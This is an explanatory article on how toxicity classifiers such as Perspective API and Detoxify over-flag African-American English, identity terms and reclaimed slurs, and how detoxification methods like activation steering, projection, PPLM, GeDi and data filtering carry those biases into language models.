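# How the choice of toxicity classifier shapes what representation-level detoxification removes

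## What toxicity classifiers score and what it means to remove toxicity inside a model

Toxicity classifiers are machine-learning models that score how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. Websites use them to moderate comments, and researchers use them to build and test methods that stop language models from producing abuse. Some of these methods, known as representation-level detoxification, change the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, or the weights that produce those numbers.

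Suppose a developer finds a pattern in a model's internal numbers that separates abusive comments from harmless ones, and removes it. The model stops completing prompts with insults. But it may also lose the ability to write a story about two gay men who open a bakery, or to finish a sentence in African-American English in the same variety. Whether it does depends on what else the developer removed along with the abuse, and so in part on which texts a classifier, or the people who trained it, had counted as toxic.

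Toxicity classifiers over-flag some language, meaning that they score harmless text as toxic. The worry about editing models starts with over-flagging in three kinds of language: African-American English (AAE), identity terms and reclaimed slurs. AAE is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In AAE, for instance, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is at work now. Studies often compare AAE with White-aligned English (WAE), the usage more typical of White speakers. An identity term names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targets use as a neutral or affectionate term, as many people now use "queer" of themselves.

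### From human ratings to a toxicity score

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used it, in 18 languages, almost two billion times a day. It scores a text from 0 to 1 on each requested attribute, mainly toxicity, but also others such as severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation, whatever the writer meant.

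The scores start with crowd workers, who read a comment and rate it "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used this scale to label 1.8 million comments from online forums, 8% of which were labeled toxic. Up to ten people rate each comment. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a version of the data in which the label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6.

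A classifier learns to predict such labels from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw and Google Research built one version. They first trained a neural network to restore missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments. They then trained it further on comments that people had rated, so that its output, a value from 0 to 1, matched the raters' labels as closely as possible. The network never gets a definition of toxicity, only comments and ratings, and it learns to use any feature of the text that helps predict the rating. Some of those features may be spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that they are linked to it in the data but do not make it true.

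Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the attribute in the comment. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a collection in which half the texts are toxic, which no real forum resembles. If a score of 0.8 were an exact probability in such a collection, the same evidence would give a probability of about 26% in a collection where only 8% of comments are toxic, like the one that Borkan and colleagues labelled. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that the service scores each text without information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before, so a word gets the same score from a friend as from an attacker.

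Moderators and researchers often need a yes-or-no answer, so they pick a threshold. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, a tool for comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. Many research papers use 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers often choose the threshold ad hoc or don't report it. A comment that scores 0.75 would therefore count as toxic in a study that uses 0.7 but be accepted by a website that uses the plugin's default.

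Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. The labelling scheme will outlast the service because Jigsaw published large sets of rated comments through competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, and many other classifiers are trained on this "Jigsaw data". Jigsaw's *Research* lists about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, rated by 5,000 crowd workers, and about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. A third competition, on multilingual classification, combined the two sets.

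Detoxify is the most widely used of the open classifiers. Laura Hanu built it at the company Unitary as a group of three models, one for each Jigsaw competition from 2018 to 2020. According to the rating scale in the documentation for one of them, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a "Toxic" comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "somewhat likely" to make the rater leave the discussion or give up on sharing a view. Hartmann and colleagues instead describe a Jigsaw annotation scheme in which either rudeness or an expected departure was enough for a toxic label. Jigsaw may have changed its instructions between sets of comments, but the incomplete documentation makes this hard to settle. Either way, replacing Perspective with Detoxify changes the network but keeps Jigsaw's notion of toxicity.

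### Directions, projection and steering

A toxicity classifier scores the text a language model produces, so representation-level methods need something inside the model that corresponds to that score. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods that need no retraining by whether they act on the model's input, internals or output. Methods that act on the internals require access to the model's hidden states or weights, so outsiders can apply them only to models whose developers have published the weights.

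A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token by a vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model used in much of this research, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. A vector of two numbers describes an arrow on a sheet of paper, and a vector of 1,024 numbers describes an arrow in a space with 1,024 axes. The direction of a vector is where the arrow points, whatever its length. A subspace is everything one can reach by stretching, shrinking, reversing and adding a given set of arrows. For example, two arrows that do not lie along the same line produce a plane.

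Researchers look for directions because many think models represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this "linear representation hypothesis" among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (Wang, Sudhakar and Ji, 2021) was an early application of the idea to toxicity. A toxic direction is a single vector that a method identifies with toxicity, and a toxic subspace is the span of several such vectors.

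*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used method called difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not, average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Some use matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts meant to differ only in toxicity. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair have in common, but any other consistent difference between the two groups stays in the result.

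Once they have a direction, researchers can remove it by projection. Let h be an activation and v the toxic direction, scaled to length one (a unit vector). The edited activation is

h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far h extends along v. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·v = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the part of h that lies along v is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting that part from h leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero, so nothing along v remains. An activation at right angles to v, such as (1.6, −1.2), is unchanged.

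Steering shifts every activation it is applied to by the same amount, whereas projection shifts each one by as much as it extends along v. Steering away from toxicity gives h' = h − αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation (2, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2), which still extends one unit along v. The activation (1.6, −1.2), which projection left unchanged, becomes (1.0, −2.0), which points partly away from v. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes both operations, calling steering "activation addition" and projection "directional ablation".

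Projection extends to a subspace by subtracting the component along each of several unit vectors at right angles to one another. It also works on weights. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, which replaces a weight matrix W with (I − P)W, where P picks out the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace and I leaves a vector unchanged. The edited matrix's output has no component in that subspace for any input, and because the edit is made only once, it adds no computation when the model runs.

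These formulas remove an activation's component along v regardless of why it is there. If the activations for an insult and for a harmless sentence about gay people both have such a component, both lose it. Whether both have one is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the researchers derived v.

### Where a toxicity signal enters

A judgement about what is toxic can enter a representation-level detoxification method at four stages: making or labelling the training texts, choosing which directions count as toxic, setting the strength of the edit, and grading the result. All four appear in an experiment on GPT-2 medium by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

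Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 90% of 561,808 Jigsaw comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe is a simple classifier that takes GPT-2's activations as input and learns a direction that separates the two labels. It reached 94% accuracy on the remaining comments. They then gave GPT-2 sentences from Wikipedia, used the probe to steer the continuations towards toxicity, and paired each result with an ordinary continuation of the same sentence, producing 24,576 pairs. Uppaal and colleagues later drew the matched pairs for ProFS from this set. Jigsaw's raters therefore influenced ProFS through the probe and the text it helped generate, even though ProFS finds its subspace without calling any classifier.

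Lee and colleagues searched the model's weights for toxic directions. Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 stored vectors that it adds to the activations in varying amounts. The team ranked these vectors by how closely their direction matched the probe's, kept the top 128, and extracted the main directions from that group. The Jigsaw labels, through the probe, thus determined which parts of the model counted as toxic. Other researchers select directions by hand, for example by keeping the one whose removal has the clearest effect. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses no stored direction. Its method estimates which small change to the vectors that represent the input would lower a toxicity score and applies it, so the scorer effectively determines the direction for each text.

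Choosing the strength of an edit involves a trade-off, because a large enough change will damage the model's writing in general. Researchers usually check for this damage with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. If the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in twenty, its perplexity on that text is 20. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, and the same model can have a low perplexity on encyclopedia articles and a high one on conversation in AAE. Lee and colleagues steered by subtracting α times a toxic vector from the activations at the last layer. They set α so that perplexity on Wikipedia text roughly matched that of another copy of GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned to prefer the non-toxic text in each of their pairs. With the probe's direction, perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.56. They did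 not set α directly by a toxicity score, but a developer could increase α until a classifier's average score fell below some target. Projection has no α, because it removes the whole component. Its strength depends on how many directions and layers the edit covers. Uppaal and colleagues remove two directions per layer from GPT-2 and ten from larger models, starting around the middle of the network.

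To measure toxicity, Lee and colleagues gave the model 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts known to elicit extremely toxic continuations and scored its outputs with Perspective API. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Uppaal and colleagues scored outputs from the same prompts with Detoxify. In both studies, Jigsaw's notion of toxicity helped determine what the researchers removed and how they measured success.

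## How toxicity classifiers misjudge dialect and mentions of minority groups

### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers published one of the first measurements of over-flagging in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). Early versions of their classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, "homosexual" four times and "Muslim" twice. Other terms showed little imbalance. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "feminist" was equally common in both.

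These frequencies make the word "gay" useful for predicting toxicity. A comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment (3% divided by 0.5%). In the team's test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 11% of those containing "black". Labeling every comment that contained "gay" as toxic would then be right more often than not. The neural networks that Dixon and colleagues trained could in principle use the surrounding words to tell an insult from a self-description, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word for them to learn the difference.

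To measure the effect, the team wrote sentence templates and inserted different identity terms. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever term goes in, and "I hate all [term]" is always toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they calculated the false positive rate FPR_t, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier called toxic, and compared it with the rate FPR for all terms together:

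false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

A classifier that treats every term alike scores zero, even if it makes many mistakes. The templates are artificial, but they isolate the effect of the term because nothing else varies.

The original classifier had a disparity score of 74.13. Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected terms harmlessly. For each term, they added enough to bring the share of toxic texts into line with the rest of the data, balancing short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be short. The score fell to 52.94. Adding the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages did not help (77.72), so the improvement came from the content of the passages. The classifier trained with the targeted passages still ranked ordinary toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before.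 But 71% of the disparity remained, and the method only helps with terms that someone has listed.

### African-American English

Researchers cannot test a dialect by swapping one word for another, because it differs from other varieties in grammar, spelling and vocabulary all at once. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead used a statistical model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built this model in 2016 from about 60 million tweets, which they matched by location with census data on race. Sap and colleagues applied it to two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. In the smaller collection, the estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the larger, it had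 a correlation of 0.35 with the label "abusive". (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets offensive, but only 9.0% of harmless WAE tweets. The one trained on the larger collection labelled 26.0% of harmless AAE tweets abusive, against 4.5% for WAE. Tweets counted as harmless if the crowd workers had not given them a negative label, so the classifiers were making mistakes that the raters had not made. Raters had labelled 77% of the tweets in the smaller collection offensive, so its classifier probably had few harmless AAE tweets to learn from, which may have contributed to its errors.

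Perspective API had a similar problem at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95, although in AAE "his ass" can simply mean "him". The size of the dialect gap depends heavily on which tweets a study uses. In December 2018, Perspective's scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE in the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from a general collection. The people who assembled the labelled collections had searched partly for words common in abuse, so their AAE tweets probably contain more swearing and slurs than everyday AAE does.

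Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the gap was limited to a few datasets. They trained the same simple type of classifier, based only on words and short phrases, on five labelled sets of tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in WAE, according to Blodgett's model. The table shows how often each classifier applied its most frequent negative label.

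| Who labelled the training tweets | Training tweets | Label | AAE tweets | WAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers (2016) | 16,849 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists (2016) | 6,909 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Crowd workers in the US (2017) | 24,783 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| A research team (2017) | 20,360 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, about half in Venezuela (2018) | 91,951 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

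Part of the gap could come from particular words. The variant of the n-word that ends in -a, which many Black speakers use casually, was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets as in the WAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the tweets containing this word, and separately on only those containing "b*tch". Most of the gaps shrank but did not disappear, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word variant, the classifier trained on the US crowd workers' labels labelled 41.8% of AAE tweets offensive, against 34.7% of WAE tweets, but it labelled a smaller share of the AAE tweets hate speech. Among tweets with "b*tch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of AAE tweets hateful, against 2.7% of WAE tweets. These two words therefore don't explain the whole gap, though other swear words may explain some of the rest. Nobody had read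 the tweets to establish which were really abusive, so the study shows how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets but not how often they were wrong.

### Biased labels and biased samples

Two faults in the training data can make a classifier flag harmless text as toxic. One is annotation bias, where raters label harmless text as toxic, for example because they misread a dialect. The other is sampling bias, where the mix of texts is misleading even if every label is right. People often aim abuse at minorities, so the names of those groups appear often in toxic texts, and the data contain too few harmless mentions to balance them.

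These faults need different repairs. Dixon and colleagues could reduce sampling bias by adding harmless text about gay people. But if raters mistake AAE for abuse, having the same raters label more AAE tweets will produce more wrong labels. Better-informed raters would correct those labels but would do little for a classifier whose training data contains hardly any friendly comments with the word "gay".

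Sap and colleagues (2019) tested for annotation bias by varying what raters knew about each tweet. They asked three separate groups of crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them personally and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. For tweets in AAE, the share of "yes" answers to the question about anyone fell from 42.5% to 33.1% when workers knew the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they knew the likely race. The share of "yes" answers to the personal question fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with information about race, but the drop to 23.2% with information about dialect was not statistically significant.

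The experiment shows that the same words can get a different label when raters know more about the speaker, but the reason is less clear. Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that AAE speakers consider harmless. Some workers may have understood the tweets better, while others may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were White. Even with the extra information, workers thought that nearly a third of the AAE tweets could offend someone. Some of those tweets may well have been offensive, since the sample included tweets from every toxicity category.

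Raters' beliefs also affect their labels. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the US to rate 15 posts, and 173 people to rate a larger set of 571. The posts included anti-Black statements, harmless and vulgar posts in AAE, and posts with swearing. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard questionnaire on racist beliefs. Among the 641, those who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51).

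The results for AAE were weaker. Participants with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (a correlation of 0.09), but in the group of 641, no attitude predicted how offensive people found these posts. In the study with more posts, some containing swearing or slurs, conservative raters and those with traditional values rated AAE as somewhat more offensive. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE, contrary to what the researchers expected. Recruiting more Black raters might therefore not be enough to correct the labels. Raters' familiarity with the dialect, or their attitudes to it, may matter more than their race.

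In a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different groups of people. On AAE posts, the scores matched the racism ratings of people who believe there is one correct way to use English more closely than those of people who do not. On anti-Black posts, the scores matched the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs somewhat more closely than those of people who scored low (correlations of 0.29 and 0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

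Sampling bias contributes to the over-flagging of dialect as well as identity terms, so annotation bias is not the only cause of the dialect problem. Davidson and colleagues point out that the US crowd workers' dataset began with a search for terms from an online dictionary of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search brought in a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, many of them containing words that raters penalise. Relying on expertise alone is also risky, since the classifier trained on the activists' labels classified AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as WAE tweets.

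Outsiders can measure Perspective's dialect gap but cannot tell how much of it comes from the raters, their instructions or the comments they read. Borkan and colleagues, at Jigsaw, listed the mix of people who comment online, the biases of raters and the selection of comments for labelling as possible causes, but did not try to separate them. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed the service, note that Jigsaw has not documented who the raters were.

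### What recent audits find

The scores from 2018 are out of date because Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective several times, without publishing a record of the changes. Other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, the source of the test prompts for the GPT-2 experiments. Hartmann and colleagues report that about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The 2026 review still lists AAE among the kinds of language that Perspective over-flags, but the studies it cites for this date from 2019 and 2021.

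More recently, Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an open classifier that Unitary trained on the data from Jigsaw's first competition. Ghimire used Blodgett's corpus to select 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. The average "identity hate" score was low for both (0.046 and 0.005) but almost nine times as high for AAE. Half of the AAE tweets had a toxicity score below about 0.05, so the difference in average toxicity comes mainly from a minority of tweets with high scores. Some of those may have been abusive, since Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and had no one check them. Ghimire also did not test the newer Detoxify models, including the one that Unitary trained for Jigsaw's competition on unintended bias. Detoxify's documentation, quoted by Hartmann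 and colleagues, warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

In one of Ghimire's examples, toxic-bert gave a score of 0.68 to a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, and 0.90 to the same sentence about a Muslim man. At a threshold of 0.7, only the sentence about the Muslim man is labelled toxic. At 0.5 both are, so the final labels don't show the bias.

Commercial services still had problems with identity terms in 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as Perspective, with about five million queries, and found that they often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five over-flagged content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often repeat its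 words). OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

OpenAI's service looked worse in another audit. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) ran four commercial classifiers, including Perspective and OpenAI's, on Jigsaw comments that mention a group, and compared how often each classifier flagged comments about different groups. All four had their largest gaps between comments about different sexual orientations. OpenAI's gaps were the largest overall, and those of Google's general moderation service were close to zero.

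The disagreement probably comes more from the measures than from the services. Hartmann and colleagues counted errors against existing labels. Achara and Chhabra's main measure compares the share of comments flagged in each group, whether or not the flags are correct. If comments about gay people in the Jigsaw data really are abusive more often, even a perfect classifier would show a gap, while a classifier that flagged everything would show none. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the other three. A small gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that a classifier avoids flagging harmless comments.

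Comparing classifiers on texts that are all harmless avoids this difficulty and shows how much the choice of classifier can matter. *SLAyiNG* (2025) introduces a collection of queer slang with examples that people judged harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier made for filtering Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, labeled 7.8% of the examples toxic, while HateBERT, a model built to detect abusive language, labeled 31.2% toxic. Reclaimed slurs got the highest scores, but the classifiers sometimes scored other terms just as high. Many of these came from drag slang with roots in Black and Latino communities, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). A developer who chose HateBERT over the Dolma classifier would therefore start with four times as many false positives on harmless queer slang.

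### Hate that uses no marked words

Classifiers also miss some implicit hate speech, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or open insults, for example by claiming that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial services missed too much implicit hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The same services also over-flagged harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people.

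Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both errors occur because the systems judge a message by its words and not by what it does. They tested five open systems on HateCheck, a public suite of short test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult and included mentions of minority groups, counter-speech, negated hate and friendly swearing, so the error rates are probably higher than on everyday text. In English, a toxicity classifier flagged 51.8% of these harmless sentences and missed 42.1% of the implicit hate. A simple list of offensive words flagged 52.7% and missed 60.7%. Guard models, which are language models trained to check for unsafe content, missed far less implicit hate in English but flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless sentences.

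The word list caught some implicit hate, but largely because the hateful sentences contained words such as "gay" and "black", which also triggered its false alarms. Without those words, the list would flag fewer harmless sentences about gay and Black people but miss more of the hate aimed at them.

The evidence that both errors, flagging harmless text and missing abuse, fall on the same people is still patchy. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that most research on over-flagged dialects concerns varieties of English, while most research on missed abuse concerns languages with little training data. In their own tests, only one of the five systems made both errors most often in the same language. More often, a language was prone to one error or the other. The toxicity classifier flagged 57.8% of the harmless sentences in Portuguese and missed 24.6% of the implicit hate, whereas in French it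 flagged 41.9% and missed 54.3%. They attribute this to using the same threshold for every language even though the classifier generally gives higher scores in some languages than in others.

Adjusting the threshold would not solve the problem. Given a random piece of implicit hate and a random harmless sentence from the English test, the toxicity classifier scores the hateful one higher only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The people who labelled the English sentences were right about 99% of the time, although HateCheck kept only sentences on which most of them agreed. Because the classifier's scores overlap this much, raising the threshold to protect harmless speech about minorities would let through more implicit hate against them, and lowering it would flag more of the harmless speech.

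## The case that detoxification removes minority speech along with abuse

If a toxicity classifier links the word "gay" or the grammar of African American English to abuse, then lowering a language model's toxicity score may also make the model worse at handling either. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, argue that this happens whatever technique a developer uses, because the harm comes from the labels. Every technique they tested learns from comments labelled toxic or non-toxic and picks up the biases in those labels. A stronger edit follows the labels more closely and so does more damage. They expect the same failure when developers control other attributes of a text, such as sentiment, because sentiment data also contain racial bias.

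### Four techniques trained on the same labels

Xu and colleagues tested the argument by applying four very different detoxification techniques to GPT-2 medium and looking for the same damage in each. All four used Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, excluding comments on which raters disagreed (those that between 10% and 50% had called toxic).

One technique, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains the model further on the non-toxic comments, which is meant to make it less likely to produce toxic text. Another, output filtering, generates ten continuations of a prompt with the unchanged model and returns the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

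Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, introduced a third technique, which changes the probability of each possible next token. A second, smaller language model, trained on the labelled comments, estimates for every candidate token x how likely the text is to be non-toxic if it continues with x. GeDi then multiplies the two models' probabilities:

new probability of x ∝ P(x) × P(non-toxic | x)^ω

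The exponent ω sets the strength of detoxification. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the original model, and the smaller model gives them a 0.9 and a 0.5 probability of being non-toxic. With ω = 0.3, the first token becomes 1.2 times as likely as the second. With ω = 30, the default, it becomes about 45 million times as likely, so a moderate difference in the estimates effectively bans the second token.

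### How PPLM changes a model's activations

The fourth technique, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), is the only one of the four that modifies activations while the model generates text, so it is the most similar of them to steering and projection. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) designed it to control topic and sentiment as well as toxicity.

For detoxification, they first train a one-layer classifier on Jigsaw data. It takes the average of the language model's final activations over a text and predicts whether the text is toxic. The classifier then guides the language model as it writes. A language model produces one token at a time, and at every layer it stores vectors for the earlier tokens, which it uses to compute the next one. Call this store H. Before each new token, PPLM calculates the gradient g, which is the direction in which a small change to H would most increase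 the classifier's probability that the text is non-toxic. It then adds a step in that direction to the accumulated change ΔH, which starts at zero:

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

Here α is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how much the method evens out differences in gradient length. PPLM usually repeats this step three to ten times. It then recomputes the next-token probabilities from H + ΔH, picks a token, and repeats the whole process for the following token.

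Left unchecked, these steps soon produce gibberish that the classifier scores as non-toxic, so PPLM has two safeguards. Each step penalizes moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the original model. PPLM also blends the edited probabilities with the original ones, giving the edited ones a weight of 0.8 to 0.95. Blending keeps the text fluent but does little to restore a word the edit has suppressed. If the original model gave a word a probability of 10% and the edit cut it to 0.1%, blending with a weight of 0.9 would raise it to only about 0.16%.

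Steering adds the same vector every time, while PPLM computes a new change for each token, so PPLM's effect depends more on the context. In both methods, the labels can determine the direction of the change. If the classifier's toxicity score rises with the word "gay", PPLM's gradient will tend to point away from activations that lead to that word. The same may not be true of projection, since some projection methods find their directions without a classifier.

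In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, PPLM reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% after nonsense prompts designed to provoke racist text. After ordinary one-word prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks", a difference of one continuation in 50. Krause and colleagues had people rate GeDi's output, and the version they recommend scored lower on toxicity than plain GPT-2 (1.17 against 1.45 on a three-point scale) and slightly higher on linguistic quality. Neither team measured whether the model could still write harmlessly about minority groups or continue a text in AAE.

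### What happened to dialect and identity terms

Xu and colleagues measured this with perplexity. For dialect, they used pairs of tweets that express the same thing, one in AAE and one in WAE, so the two differ little in topic. For identity terms, they collected 1,000 tweets containing at least one of 26 words, such as "lesbian", "Mexican" and "Muslim".

With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless WAE tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with identity terms. This means the edited model gave the actual next token, on average, about half its former probability in the WAE tweets and less than a quarter in the tweets with identity terms. Perplexity also rose more on harmless AAE tweets than on harmless WAE tweets, and DAPT and GeDi showed the same pattern. Filtering has no perplexity of its own because it only chooses among finished texts.

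The gap widened as the team strengthened the detoxification. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and the ratio rose to about 400 as they increased ω. The rise matters more than the final figure, because GeDi can push the probability of some tokens close to zero, and a few such tokens are enough to make perplexity extremely high. At the default ω of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the team used an ω of 0.3 for their main comparison.

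They also asked crowd workers to judge the models' writing. They prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE and 50 WAE tweets and had them add 30 tokens. Three workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The workers found the detoxified text less toxic but usually worse. More than 80% thought GeDi strayed further from the topic than GPT-2, and they rated every technique except DAPT as less fluent.

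Quality was lower still after AAE prompts in topic, fluency and style. The drop was largest for topic, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. One pair of prompts began a story about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The 100 prompts were spread over four techniques, so the result for any one technique may rest on few examples, but the direction was the same for all four.

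The team chose harmless tweets by using Perspective API to remove toxic ones, but Perspective too often flags tweets that are written in African American English (AAE) or contain identity terms. The test therefore probably left out some of the harmless tweets that a detoxified model would handle worst, which may have made the damage look smaller than it was.

### Training on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found similar damage with a different model and technique. They trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They compared the loss per token of these models with that of a model trained on the whole collection. This loss is the natural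 logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.7 doubles perplexity.

Filtering raised the loss on every group of text tested, but more on text by or about marginalized groups. The unfiltered model already predicted AAE tweets worse than WAE tweets (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, or a perplexity of about 250 against 118), and filtering widened the gap. Sentences from Wikipedia gave clearer evidence that filtering can also create new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (3.412 and 3.414), but filtering raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), yet filtering raised the loss on that text the most.

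The team also examined the outputs that Perspective still scored above 0.5. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of these outputs from the unfiltered model but in 30.2% of those from the most heavily filtered one. For "Muslim" the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Because high-scoring outputs became much rarer overall, these increases do not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people or Muslims more often. Many of the remaining high-scoring outputs were probably harmless. When one of the researchers read 50 random continuations, 32% were false positives, 34% were unclear and 34% were toxic.

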